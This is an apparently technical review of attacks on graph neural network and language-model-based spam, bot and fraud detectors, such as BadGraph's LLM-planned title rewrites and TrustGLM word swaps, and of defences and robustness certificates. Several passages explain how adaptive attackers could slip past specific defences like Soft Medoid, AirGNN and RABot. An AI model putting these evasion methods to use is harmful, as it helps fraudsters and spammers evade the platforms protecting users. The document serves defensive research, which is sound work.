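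An attacker who writes text for one encoder cannot control which encoder the detector uses. Lei and colleagues tested text written for each of two encoders on Cora against GCNs that used either one. The table shows the GCNs' accuracy when the attack placed its links at random.

| Text added to the network | Detector uses bag of words | Detector uses GTR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| Written for a bag of words (WTGIA) | 48.3% | 78.2% |
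| Written for GTR (ITGIA) | 84.9% | 66.7% |

The word-frequency attack lowered the score of the detector it was designed for by 38 points and that of the other detector by 9. The text recovered from GTR vectors barely affected the bag-of-words detector, because it consisted largely of unusual words outside that detector's vocabulary. Each row uses the same kind of new nodes and links throughout, so the difference comes mostly from how the detector encodes the text. Better writing would not solve this problem for the attacker, because the text would still be designed for a different encoder from the one the detector uses.

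A defender can also replace the GNN with a language model that classifies each paper from its text and that of some of its neighbours. On Cora, WTGIA lowered the accuracy of such a classifier from 78.6% to 74.8%. Ignoring the neighbours would have made the classifier immune to the added nodes but lowered its accuracy to 67.9%, a bigger loss than the attack caused. On PubMed, ignoring them did not reduce accuracy. A spam filter would usually lose more accuracy by ignoring neighbours, because a short spam message often contains much less evidence of its class than a paper's abstract does.

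### GraphTextack: choosing content and links together

Researchers later attacked detectors that combine language models with graphs. In a language-model-enhanced GNN, a language model encodes or explains each node's text, and a GNN then does the message passing. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) poisoned such detectors by adding nodes before training.

GraphTextack searches by imitating evolution. Each candidate consists of a new node's links and a category from which to draw its content. The attack scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, combines their links and categories, makes random changes and repeats. The score is

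$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{v\in N_2}|C_v-C'_v|+\beta\,\mathrm{PR}$$

where $N_2$ is the set of nodes within two hops of the new one, and $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the detector's confidence in its label for node $v$ before and after the addition. PR is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the network. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. The first part rewards any change in confidence, including a rise, so it is only a rough guide to damage.

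The main target was One-for-All, which encodes text with a language model and passes the result to a GNN. On Cora, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.0% when the new nodes made up 1% of the network, to 65.8% at 3% and to 62.0% at 5%. On PubMed, adding 5% lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 42.1%. The search beat WTGIA on most networks, though WTGIA did slightly better at 3% and 5% on a network of Wikipedia articles.

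GraphTextack gives each new node features sampled from existing nodes in the chosen category. It does not write any posts, so these figures do not show that an attacker could write the necessary ones. Sampling avoids impossible feature vectors, and an attacker could in principle reproduce the features by copying a real post, but a platform can easily look for copies.

The attack needs no access to the detector's internals, but for every candidate it has to try out the new node and read the detector's confidence for all nodes within two hops. Few platforms would provide this much feedback. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra tested the attack with parts of its search and scoring removed, but those tests did not separate the effect of the content from the effect of the links.

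The text-only attacks tested were existing methods that introduce typos, insert look-alike characters or substitute words. Even the most damaging of these lowered One-for-All's accuracy on Cora only to 74.4%, and on a network of Amazon products from 83.5% to 75.5%.

### BadGraph: rewriting the target

Text edits did much more damage in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker rewrote the target's own text after training. The attack, BadGraph, uses a language model to plan all the changes and needs no access to the detector.

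BadGraph first uses its own GNN to find candidate nodes that differ most from the target. The language model removes the target's link to its most relevant neighbour and adds one to the least related candidate. It then rewrites the target's title to fit that candidate's category, adding a keyword from the candidate and keeping some of the original words. In one example, a paper on separating mixed signals gained a link to a paper on type systems in genetic programming.

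Chen and colleagues attacked both GNNs and language models that read a description of the graph. The table gives accuracy on Cora. SBERT and TAPE use language models to encode text, and GraphSAGE is a GNN that processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

| Detector | No attack | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with SBERT | 87.1% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 56.0% |
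| GCN with TAPE | 89.7% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 69.9% |
| GraphSAGE with SBERT | 86.0% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 21.1% | 38.5% | 16.3% |

The new text alone lowered the accuracy of the GCN with SBERT by 7 points and the changed links alone by 9, but the two together lowered it by 31. They reinforce each other because both point towards the same wrong category. When the researchers took the keyword from one node and linked the target to a different one, the GCN's accuracy fell only to 63.9%.

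The language models depended mostly on the target's own text. DeepSeek-V3 lost 46 points when titles were rewritten and only 5 when links were changed. Text edits also hurt GraphSAGE much more than the GCN, probably because GraphSAGE keeps more of the target's own features, which should also make it less sensitive to an edited neighbour.

BadGraph's rewriting may change text too much to be a fair test of topic classifiers. A title rewritten to fit another category may now belong there, so a detector that relabels it has not clearly made a mistake. This objection applies less to spam, because changing the topic of a post doesn't change whether the account belongs to a spammer.

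### TrustGLM: reliance on text and on links

The word swaps that Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested in *TrustGLM* are less open to that objection because they replace words with others of similar meaning. The attacker sees only the label the detector assigns and keeps adjusting the target's text until that label changes. In separate tests, the attacker changes links instead of text.

The three detectors are graph language models, which feed information about the network into a language model. LLaGA supplies a sequence of encoded nodes from around the target, while GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator use a GNN to summarise the neighbourhood. The table compares TextHoaxer, one of two word-swapping attacks, with a version of Nettack that changes only links.

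| Detector and network | No attack | Word swaps | Changed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 89.0% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| LLaGA, Amazon products | 73.1% | 45.7% | 30.2% |
| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7% | 41.5% | 60.5% |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 94.4% | 72.2% | 94.1% |
| GraphPrompter, Amazon products | 80.0% | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| GraphTranslator, Cora | 24.5% | 20.6% | 24.9% |
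| GraphTranslator, PubMed | 64.1% | 50.7% | 64.1% |
| GraphTranslator, Amazon products | 24.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

GraphPrompter fits the idea that a detector is most vulnerable to changes in whatever it relies on. It lost 20 points or more to word swaps on every network and little to changed links, so it evidently gets most of its evidence from text. LLaGA is harder to classify because it was vulnerable to both, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues describe it as reliant on text when explaining one result and on the graph when explaining another. GraphTranslator's small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because it was already wrong about three quarters of the time on two of the three networks.

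Training on altered texts was a partial defence. On Cora, it raised LLaGA's accuracy under word swaps from 46.7% to 67.9% and GraphPrompter's from 41.5% to 49.8%.

### Robustness to poisoned training text

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They built 24 detectors by pairing each of eight language-model text encoders with each of three GNNs, and compared them with the same GNNs using older encoders such as a bag of words. Before training, they altered the texts of the training nodes (about 10% of each network) with typos, substituted words or paraphrases. They left all links unchanged and measured accuracy on the test nodes.

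Paraphrasing was the most damaging text attack, but the baseline detectors lost at most 7.9% of their original accuracy to it. They lost up to 15.5% to an attack that changed 20% of the links. On a network of papers from 2023 or later, most of the language-model-enhanced detectors lost less accuracy to paraphrasing than the baselines did. That network is a useful test because many of the language models were trained before its papers appeared, so they could not have memorised the papers' categories.

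Contrary to the general conclusion, 20 of the 24 enhanced detectors on PubMed lost a larger share of their accuracy to paraphrasing than the baseline with the same GNN. For example, a GCN with the encoder E5-Large lost 4.7%, compared with 0.8% for its baseline. The enhanced detectors were usually still more accurate after paraphrasing because they had started higher.

Poisoned text also lowered accuracy more when the links were damaged. After an attack on PubMed's links, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large by another 7.6 points, but the baseline's by only 0.7.

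### Why the findings seem to conflict

Language-model-enhanced detectors thus appear robust to text edits in one set of experiments and fragile in others. Differences between the attacks explain most of this disagreement.

| Experiment | Timing | Whose text differs | Do links change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTGIA | After training | New nodes | Yes |
| GraphTextack | Before training | New nodes, with features of existing ones | Yes |
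| BadGraph, full attack | After training | The target | Yes |
| BadGraph, text only | After training | The target | No |
| Word swaps on graph language models | After training | The target | No |
| Altered training text for 24 detectors | Before training | Training nodes | No |

Text edits alone reduced performance most when the attacker edited the target after training. In that setting, the detector reads the altered text directly, and the attacker can keep revising the text or aim for a particular wrong category. The poisoning tests by Ma, Wang and Yan measured accuracy only on nodes with unaltered text. The edits could affect those nodes only by changing what the detector learned or through links to training nodes. Because the edits also preserved the texts' meaning, the detector still learned from mostly correct examples.

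Detectors can therefore learn well from slightly altered text and still misclassify a target whose text an attacker has rewritten. GraphTextack's larger effect is consistent with this because it adds nodes and links as well as content. The choice of detector also matters, since DeepSeek-V3 reads the target's title directly, whereas a GCN mixes the title's features with those of neighbouring nodes.

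### Does a neighbour's text spread harm?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a neighbour's text. A test that did so would rewrite one existing neighbour's post after training, leave the target's text and all links unchanged, and run the new post through the detector's own encoder. Comparing the result with that of a harmless rewrite would show how much the wording mattered. Single-Node's tests kept the links fixed and limited the number of changed words, but they edited features rather than writing actual text.

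Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Black Box*, came closest. In part of their experiment, the attacker could add nodes with readable text but could not link them to the target. Each new node had one link, to another node near the target, so its text was at least two hops away from the target. They used two networks of Amazon products. Books-History has book descriptions that average 228 words, and Fitness-small has product titles that average 22 words.

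Their attack, ATAG-LLM, asks GPT-4o mini for several texts that stay on topic but differ from the target. It keeps the text with the lowest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\cos(x_t,x_a)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\cos(x_i,x_a)$$

where $x_t$, $x_a$ and $x_i$ are the features of the target, the new node and the nodes around the target. The weight $w_i$ is an estimate of how much node $i$ influences the target's label, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues also added nodes with random text on the same topic. The table shows the share of targets that a two-layer GCN misclassified, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack.

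| New nodes and their text | Books-History: linked to target | Books-History: not linked to target | Fitness-small: linked to target | Fitness-small: not linked to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen text | 25.1% | 19.3% | 73.2% | 32.1% |
| 5, random text | 25.6% | 18.4% | 32.9% | 21.6% |
| 10, chosen text | 33.3% | 20.3% | 85.8% | 43.5% |
| 10, random text | 30.9% | 20.3% | 37.4% | 28.1% |

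Readable text can therefore contribute to an attack on a target it isn't directly linked to, but the effect is much weaker than with a direct link. On Fitness-small, five new nodes caused the GCN to misclassify 73% of targets when the nodes could link to the targets, and 32% when they could not.

Even the 32% is only partly due to the text. A new link to one of the target's neighbours also changes how much weight the GCN gives that neighbour, whatever the new node contains. A quarter of the targets were nodes the GCN had only just classified correctly, so small disturbances could change their labels. On Fitness-small, the chosen text beat random text by 11 to 15 points, but that attack also chose where to attach its nodes, while the random version did not. On Books-History, the chosen text did no better than random text on the same topic when the new nodes had no link to the target, so most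 of the effect there probably came from simply adding nodes.

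## Detectors that discount suspicious neighbours

The attacks described so far work because a detector accepts whatever content a neighbour supplies. A defender can give unusual neighbours less weight, remove some links before message passing, or train the detector on attacked examples. Such defences often look strong until someone designs an attack against them. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) cites Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. The hardest test of a defence is therefore an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and plans the attack around it.

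### An average that resists extreme neighbours

In a plain average, a single neighbour can move the result any distance if its score is extreme enough. A median resists this, because making one value more extreme does not change which value is in the middle. Geisler and colleagues adapted the idea to the lists of numbers that a GNN averages. They started from the medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. Their Soft Medoid is a weighted average in which central inputs count most:

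$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation of input $i$, and the inputs are the node itself and its neighbours. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights favour inputs near the centre. When $T$ is close to zero, the most central input gets all the weight, and when $T$ is very large, the result is a plain average.

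The number of neighbours matters because the inputs in effect vote. Suppose $n$ honest inputs all have the same value and $m$ edited ones are a distance $p$ away. The weight of an edited input relative to an honest one is then

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(n-m)\,p}{T}\Big).$$

With $T=1$ and $p=2$, if one of a target's nine neighbours is edited, the target and the other eight neighbours make nine unedited inputs, and the edited input gets about a ten-millionth of the weight of an unedited one. If the target has only two neighbours, there are two unedited inputs, and the edited one gets 0.14 times the weight of an unedited one. If the edited node is the only neighbour, it gets the same weight as the target, and the Soft Medoid is the plain average.

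Geisler and colleagues proved that an attacker must control half of the inputs to push the result arbitrarily far. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, a 2021 paper, proves the same for a related average, the Soft Median. The guarantee seems to hold when a target has two neighbours and one is edited, because the edited neighbour is only one of three inputs. However, it often gives little protection, for two reasons.

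The guarantee requires the honest inputs to have more than half of the total weight, but a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose a target has two neighbours, an edited one with no other links and an honest one with 99 links in all. The edited neighbour then gets more weight than the honest neighbour and the target combined.

The other reason is that honest inputs may disagree, and then an edit that is not extreme can decide the result. Suppose the target scores 0.5, its honest neighbour scores −0.3, and the neighbour the attacker controls scores 0.6. At a low temperature, the Soft Medoid returns the middle value, 0.5, and the detector flags the target. If the attacker lowers the 0.6 to −0.5, the middle value becomes −0.3, and the detector clears the target.

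An adaptive attacker would avoid extreme edits. With two unaltered inputs at the same value and $T=1$, moving the third input 5 away from them shifts the Soft Medoid by 0.02, while moving it 1.2 away shifts it by 0.16. The larger edit would shift a plain average more.

Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion to help nodes with few neighbours. Diffusion adds weighted links to other nearby nodes, so each average has more inputs. At a temperature of 1, this version classified 82.3% of nodes correctly on a version of Cora, the same as an ordinary GCN. At 0.2, the most robust setting, accuracy fell to 77.0%. Training a GCN with the Soft Medoid also took about eight times as long on that network.

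The defence was meant for attacks that add links. Geisler and colleagues found that greater robustness to changed links came with less robustness to changed features, although they also describe a setting that improves robustness to changed features. The attacks in their tests changed links and were planned on another model, so the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

### Adaptive residual connections

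A residual connection feeds a node's original content back in after each round of averaging, so that the neighbours do not wash it out. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, found that this helps ordinary nodes and harms nodes with abnormal features, because it also preserves the abnormal content. Their detector, AirGNN, sets the strength of the connection separately for each node. With the step size they used, each round is

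$$Y=\hat A X,\qquad \beta_i=\max\Big(1-\frac{c}{\|Y_i-X^0_i\|},\,0\Big),\qquad X_i\leftarrow(1-\beta_i)\,X^0_i+\beta_i\,Y_i$$

where $X^0_i$ is node $i$'s own content after a small neural network has processed it, $Y_i$ is the average over the node and its neighbours, and $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The experiments used ten rounds.

If a node's content is within $c$ of the average, $\beta_i$ is zero and the node keeps its own content. If the gap is larger, its content moves towards the average until it is exactly $c$ away. A node with abnormal content therefore depends more on its neighbours and less on its own content.

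This limits what an edited node can pass on if it has other neighbours. Suppose $c=0.5$, averages are plain, and an attacker lowers a node's score to −1.5. If the node has nine neighbours that each score 0.3, the average is 0.12 and the node's score after one round is −0.38. If its only neighbour is a target that scores 0.5, the average is −0.5 and the node's score is −1.0. The defence is weakest for accounts with a single link, and a GCN also gives the most weight to such neighbours.

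In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced the features of randomly chosen nodes with random numbers. AirGNN was more accurate than four other GNNs on both the altered and the unaltered nodes. The result on unaltered nodes is the relevant one for attacks on neighbours, but random numbers are much less harmful than a calculated edit. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) reports comparable or better results on random features from a method that adjusts the graph's data before classifying it.

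Liu and colleagues also used Nettack to change up to 80 features of 40 targets. AirGNN again did best, and its lead grew with the size of the edit. On Cora, the attacked nodes' own content had an average weight of 1.3% in the last round, compared with 7.8% for ordinary nodes. But Nettack edited the targets themselves, so the test does not show how well AirGNN resists edits to neighbours. Nettack's surrogate also has no adaptive connection, so its edits were not optimised against the defence.

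### The Single-Node attack against defended detectors

Finkelshtein and colleagues tested their one-node attack against several defended models. The attack uses each model's gradients, so it adapts to each defence to some extent. The table shows accuracy when the edited node was a random node within reach of the target, and when it was a random node that was not a direct neighbour.

| Detector | Cora: no attack | Cora: random node | Cora: not a neighbour | Citeseer: no attack | Citeseer: random node | Citeseer: not a neighbour |
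|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 80.5% | 71.5% | 76.5% | 68.5% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| Robustly trained GCN | 79.7% | 74.4% | 79.4% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 56.8% |
| GCN with Soft Medoid | 78.8% | 48.8% | 52.4% | 68.2% | 22.1% | 29.3% |
| LAT-GCN | 80.1% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 46.5% |

In tests on Cora, two robust models lost more than the undefended GCN. The Soft Medoid model lost 30 percentage points, more than three times as much as the GCN. LAT-GCN, which disturbs the network's internal representations during training, lost 18. Finkelshtein and colleagues, who ran the tests, nevertheless conclude that robust models are as vulnerable as an ordinary GCN.

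The robustly trained GCN lost 5 points on Cora, compared with 9 for the undefended one. It was trained with a method by Zügner and Günnemann that penalises the network when a limited change to node features might alter a label. It lost only 0.3 points when the edited nodes were not neighbours of the target. When the attacker chose the target's least-connected neighbour, it lost 13 points, compared with 19 for the undefended GCN.

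On Citeseer, the robustly trained GCN again lost fewer points under attack, but it started more than 10 points lower, so the undefended GCN was still more accurate. A defender who expects few attacks would do better without this training on Citeseer. On Cora, the training would lower accuracy without an attack by less than a point.

The Soft Medoid's poor result fits Geisler and colleagues' warning about feature edits. The method may do poorly because it concentrates its weight on inputs near the centre of the group. A plain average over five inputs gives an edited neighbour a fifth of the weight, but the Soft Medoid can give it much more if the neighbour stays near the centre, as it may after an edit of at most 14 words.

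Diffusion may also have contributed. Edits to nodes that were not neighbours of the target did almost as much damage to the Soft Medoid model as edits to random nodes, which would be expected if diffusion had linked distant nodes directly to the target. But Finkelshtein and colleagues describe the model only as a GCN with Soft Medoid averaging and do not mention diffusion.

They also tested GAL, which fell from 78.4% to 25.1% on Citeseer but only from 74.9% to 71.0% on PubMed. GAL is designed to hide sensitive attributes of nodes, so its failure on Citeseer is weak evidence about defences against misclassification. Its data splits also differed from the others'.

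### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training shows the detector attacked examples with their correct labels. For each labelled node, Finkelshtein and colleagues ran their attack during training and minimised the average of two errors:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[J(v_i;X)+J(v_i;X'_i)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the detector's error on node $v_i$, $X$ contains the original features, and $X'_i$ contains the features after an edit aimed at $v_i$.

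The reported results cover only PubMed. Without an attack, this training lowered the GCN's accuracy from 78.5% to 76.0%. When the attacker edited a random node, accuracy was 73.5% with the training and 74.3% without it. When the attacker edited the least-connected neighbour, accuracy was about 65% with the training and 66% without it. The attacks lowered accuracy slightly less in the model with this training, but it still ended up less accurate because it started lower.

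Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small. The model learned to resist edits aimed at the nodes it trained on, but this resistance did not carry over to new nodes. PubMed has 19,717 nodes, of which only 60 were labelled for training.

This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of labels. PubMed had the fewest labelled nodes of their four networks. The Twitter network, with 4,474, would have been a good place to test it. The robustly trained GCN also became more resistant on Cora and Citeseer, the two networks with the next fewest labels, so the training method probably matters too. Training on attacked examples also helped the malicious-domain detector MANTIS. The PubMed result is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training at a company with millions of labelled accounts.

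More recent methods try to limit the effect of feature edits without training on examples of them. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) presents two. GCORN keeps the network's weight matrices close to orthonormal, so they hardly stretch their inputs and a small edit stays small as it passes through the layers. RobustCRF corrects the trained network's predictions without changing the network, on the principle that similar inputs should get similar labels.

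### RABot: removing links before message passing

Instead of giving a suspicious neighbour less weight, a detector can drop the link. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RABot*, do this for social bots, which often follow real users to look genuine. At each layer, a small neural network estimates from each account's current representation how likely it is to be a bot. RABot keeps the link between accounts $i$ and $j$ only if

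$$1-|q_i-q_j|\ge\tau$$

where $q$ is the estimate, between 0 and 1. The network learns these estimates from labelled pairs, with a reward for rating linked accounts alike when their labels match and differently when they do not.

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 0.5. During training, a second network regularly raises or lowers it based on the spread of the account features and on recent changes in accuracy and error. RABot also generates artificial bot examples during training because real ones are scarce.

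Suppose the target's estimate is 0.9 and its neighbour's is 0.8. If the neighbour's owner edits its posts so that its estimate drops to 0.3, the similarity is 0.4 and RABot removes the link, so the edited content no longer reaches the target directly. An attacker who knows the threshold could instead lower the estimate only to 0.45, where the similarity is 0.55. RABot then keeps the link, and the neighbour supplies much weaker evidence that the target is a bot.

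Removing the link to an edited neighbour cannot restore the evidence that the neighbour provided before the edit. Suppose a detector averages scores, and a target scores −0.4 while its two neighbours score 1.0 and 0.3. The mean is 0.3, so the detector flags the target. If the owner of the first neighbour edits it and the detector responds by dropping the link, the mean of the remaining two scores is −0.05, and the target passes even though the detector ignored the new content.

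Adding RABot to a GCN raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.1% on TwiBot-20, a Twitter dataset, and from 83.6% to 86.4% on MGTAB. These gains combine the effects of link removal and the artificial bots. Zhang and colleagues used the data as collected, without an attacker who edits accounts or knows the threshold, so this comparison does not show whether RABot resists the attacks in this report.

### Feature-context consistency

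A detector can also flag a node because it does not match its neighbours. The detector in Bayram and Cordy's *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) learns from presumably honest accounts how a node's features normally relate to the average features of its neighbours, and flags nodes that do not fit the pattern. Some features normally differ between neighbours, so the detector reverses the sign of those features before comparing them.

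The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which combinations of numbers are typical of its training data. It scores how much a node's surroundings help to explain its content:

$$\text{CB}=\sum_j\Big[\mathrm{softplus}(f_j+g_j)-\mathrm{softplus}(f_j)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$$

Each unit $j$ of the network computes $f_j$ from the node's own features and $g_j$ from the average of its neighbours. When the surroundings match the learned pattern, many $g_j$ are large and positive, and so is the score. Every $g_j$ and the score are zero if a node has no neighbours. The detector flags nodes that score lower than 95% of held-out honest nodes.

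Bayram and Cordy tested a detector on 153,477 Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of them used for phishing, and on 10,984 Reddit users, 3.3% of them banned. The detector used no fraud labels. A typical honest wallet scored 1,046, while a wallet added by a simulated attacker scored 28.

The simulated attack that evaded the detector most often linked a fraudulent node to the ten best-connected honest nodes. The detector still caught 97% of these fraudulent nodes on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit. But Bayram and Cordy also gradually made an attacker's surroundings more like those of honest nodes, and the detector caught fewer than half of the attackers once the camouflage made up about 57% of the mix.

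They also tested an attacker with full access to the detector, who calculated changes to a node's features and to the average of its neighbours' features. They measured how often the detector ranked a random fraudulent node as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing would give 50%. On Ethereum, this fell from 90% with the smallest changes to 66% with the largest. On Reddit, it was 42% with moderate changes and 7% with the largest, so the detector nearly always ranked the honest node as more suspicious. A real attacker would find this harder, because changing the average requires new links or control of the neighbours.

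In these tests, an adaptive attacker disguises a new or fraudulent node. The tests do not cover an attacker who edits one existing account to change the verdict on another, because Bayram and Cordy assume that the attacker cannot change the nodes around the one being judged. The detector could be open to such an attack because it relies on an average over direct neighbours. If an honest user has only two neighbours, rewriting one of them might make that user look out of place. Honest newcomers are also at risk, because every account with no links gets a score of zero.

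### The cost of ignoring unlike neighbours

Fraudsters have reason to link to honest users, both to defraud them and to look honest themselves. In the Ethereum data, phishing wallets tend to be linked to non-phishing wallets. A detector that discounts unlike neighbours would disregard many of those links. This makes fraudsters easier to detect if their honest neighbours were making them look innocent, but harder if the mismatch was the evidence of fraud.

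Suppose two accounts post the same advertisements for medical supplies. One is linked to 20 clinics, and the other is linked to 20 teenagers who have never replied to it. The second account is more suspicious, but a detector that removes links between unlike accounts can't distinguish the two, because it leaves both with the same advertisements and no links.

A detector can lose much of its evidence when it ignores a node's neighbours. When Bayram and Cordy removed the neighbours' average from their detector, the share of simulated attackers it caught fell from 99% to 41% on Ethereum and from 96% to 9% on Reddit. The simulation exaggerates the loss, because two of the four attacks gave the fraudulent node random surroundings, which are especially easy to recognise as a mismatch. Another detector, *ARC* (2024), identifies abnormal nodes mainly by the differences between a node's representation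 and those of its surroundings. In Bayram and Cordy's tests, it caught 86% of the attackers on Reddit but 40% on Ethereum.

AirGNN has a related problem, because it treats unusual content as an error to correct. Suppose a spam account has four honest neighbours whose scores stay at −0.7, with plain averages and $c=0.5$. After repeated rounds, the account's score settles at about −0.08, and the detector clears it. This happens however high the account's own posts score, because AirGNN keeps each node within $c$ of the average. With a fixed residual connection, a high enough score would still get the account flagged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how AirGNN performs where linked nodes often have different labels.

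A detector can avoid some of this loss by judging different kinds of evidence separately and treating conflict between them as a warning. *CSC* (Qian, Zhao and Niu, 2026) uses separate classifiers for an account's text, profile, behaviour and position in the network. It adjusts the four outputs so that a given level of confidence means the same in each, and adds a fifth classifier to detect disagreement among them. An account with human-sounding posts can still look suspicious because of its links.

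When Qian and colleagues replaced the text of selected bots with similar text by humans, the text classifier became much less accurate, but the network classifier and the combined verdict remained stable. This attack changed only the bots' own text, using text copied from humans rather than text designed to mislead the whole detector. An adaptive attacker would also try to change the links, the profile and the neighbours' posts.

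## Proofs that limit how far an edit can spread

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit, such as ten changed words or one completely rewritten account, can alter a prediction. Experiments can only show that a defence stops the attacks people have tried. Within its limit, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet and attackers who know everything about the detector.

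### What a certificate guarantees

Checking every permitted edit is infeasible. An attacker who may change ten words spread over five papers in Cora has about $10^{32}$ options. A certificate instead bounds the damage that any of these edits could do.

Suppose a detector averages the scores of a post and its nine neighbours and flags the post if the average is above zero, and every text scores between −2 and 2. Rewriting one neighbour can lower the average by at most 4/10, or 0.4, so a post with an average of 0.5 stays flagged whatever the neighbour's owner writes. This bound doesn't guarantee that a post with an average of 0.35 stays flagged, but it may still do so. If none of its neighbours scores above 1, rewriting one can lower the average by at most 0.3.

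Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, call a certifier sound if every node it certifies is safe, and complete if it certifies every safe node. The rule above and the main methods below are sound but not complete, so a node without a certificate may still be safe. Chen, Marussy and colleagues calculate limits on the values that an edit could produce in each layer of a GCN, which gives them lower and upper bounds on the share of safe nodes.

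A certificate shows that a label will stay the same, not that it is correct. It can therefore prove that a detector will keep missing a spam account. So researchers report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose labels are both correct and certified, alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy without any attack. The certified ratio counts all certified nodes, including those with wrong labels.

### One network for all targets

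Most certificates cover one node at a time. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) points out that certifying each node against 100 word changes and counting the successes underestimates how many labels would survive an attack with 100 changes in total. That count assumes the attacker can make a new set of 100 changes for every target. A real attacker edits a single network, so changes made near one node leave fewer for the rest.

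Their collective certificate combines single-node certificates with the hop limit on message passing. Let $R(v)$ be the set of nodes whose content can reach node $v$. In a GNN with two layers, these are $v$ itself and everything within two hops. Undoing all the attacker's changes outside $R(v)$ would make no difference to $v$'s label, since those changes never reached it. The single-node certificate therefore has to cover only the changes inside $R(v)$. Let $p_v$ be the smallest number of changes that it cannot cover. If the attacker may add $r$ words in total, the number of labels certain to survive is at least

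$$\min_{b,\,t}\;\sum_v(1-t_v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{u\in R(v)}b_u\ge p_v\,t_v\ \text{ for every } v,\qquad\sum_u b_u\le r$$

Here $b_u$ is the number of words the attacker adds to node $u$, and $t_v$ is 1 if node $v$ loses its guarantee and 0 otherwise. Under the first condition, the attacker can remove a node's guarantee only by making at least $p_v$ changes within reach of that node. The second keeps the total number of added words within the budget. The solution is the division of the budget that removes the most guarantees.

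Suppose nodes A and B are linked, so an edit to either reaches both, while node C is in a distant part of the network. The single-node certificates cover two changes for A, three for B and two for C, so $p$ is 3, 4 and 3 respectively.

| Total changes allowed | Labels guaranteed, one node at a time | Labels guaranteed collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

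With five changes, the attacker can make four near A and B and remove both guarantees, but the one remaining change is not enough for C. If the attacker instead makes three changes near C, the remaining two are too few for A or B. At least one label stays unchanged in either case. The attacker needs at least seven changes to reach all three.

Solving this exactly takes too long on large networks, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractional values, as Torkamani did in training against edited content. Fractional values can only make the attacker stronger, so the guarantee remains valid. In the example with five changes, the relaxed problem guarantees that at least 0.58 of a label survives. Since the true number is whole, at least one label survives.

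The collective certificate guarantees that a certain number of labels survive, but not which ones. With five changes in the example, either C or one of the other two survives, so no individual owner can count on the certificate. It helps a platform that wants to limit the total damage, but adds nothing against an attacker who spends the whole budget near a single target. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) notes the same limitation in its own collective method, which reduces to an ordinary certificate when there is only one target.

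### What the figure of 351 counts

On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7.18 to 351.73. These changes are word deletions counted across all 2,110 papers in the network, so 351 is about one deletion for every six papers, not the number each paper can withstand. The detector was a GCN that labels each paper by a vote over randomly altered copies of the data.

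The average also needs some care. Schuchardt and colleagues calculate it as

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r\omega(r)}$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the certified ratio when the attacker may make $r$ deletions in total. Budgets at which more labels keep their guarantees count for more. If single-node certificates covered exactly 14 deletions for every node, this average would be 7, not 14. An average of 351 likewise does not mean that every label survives 351 deletions.

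The gain was similar with a different single-node certificate and with added words instead of deleted ones. When the attacker could add at most 21 words to each text, the average on Citeseer rose from 17.12 to 971.36. A test on Cora-ML, a version of the Cora network, also allowed the attacker to delete links. Half of the labels in that test kept their guarantees against up to 39 word deletions, compared with 6 when each node was certified separately. The calculation took less than a second on Citeseer and about five and a half minutes on PubMed.

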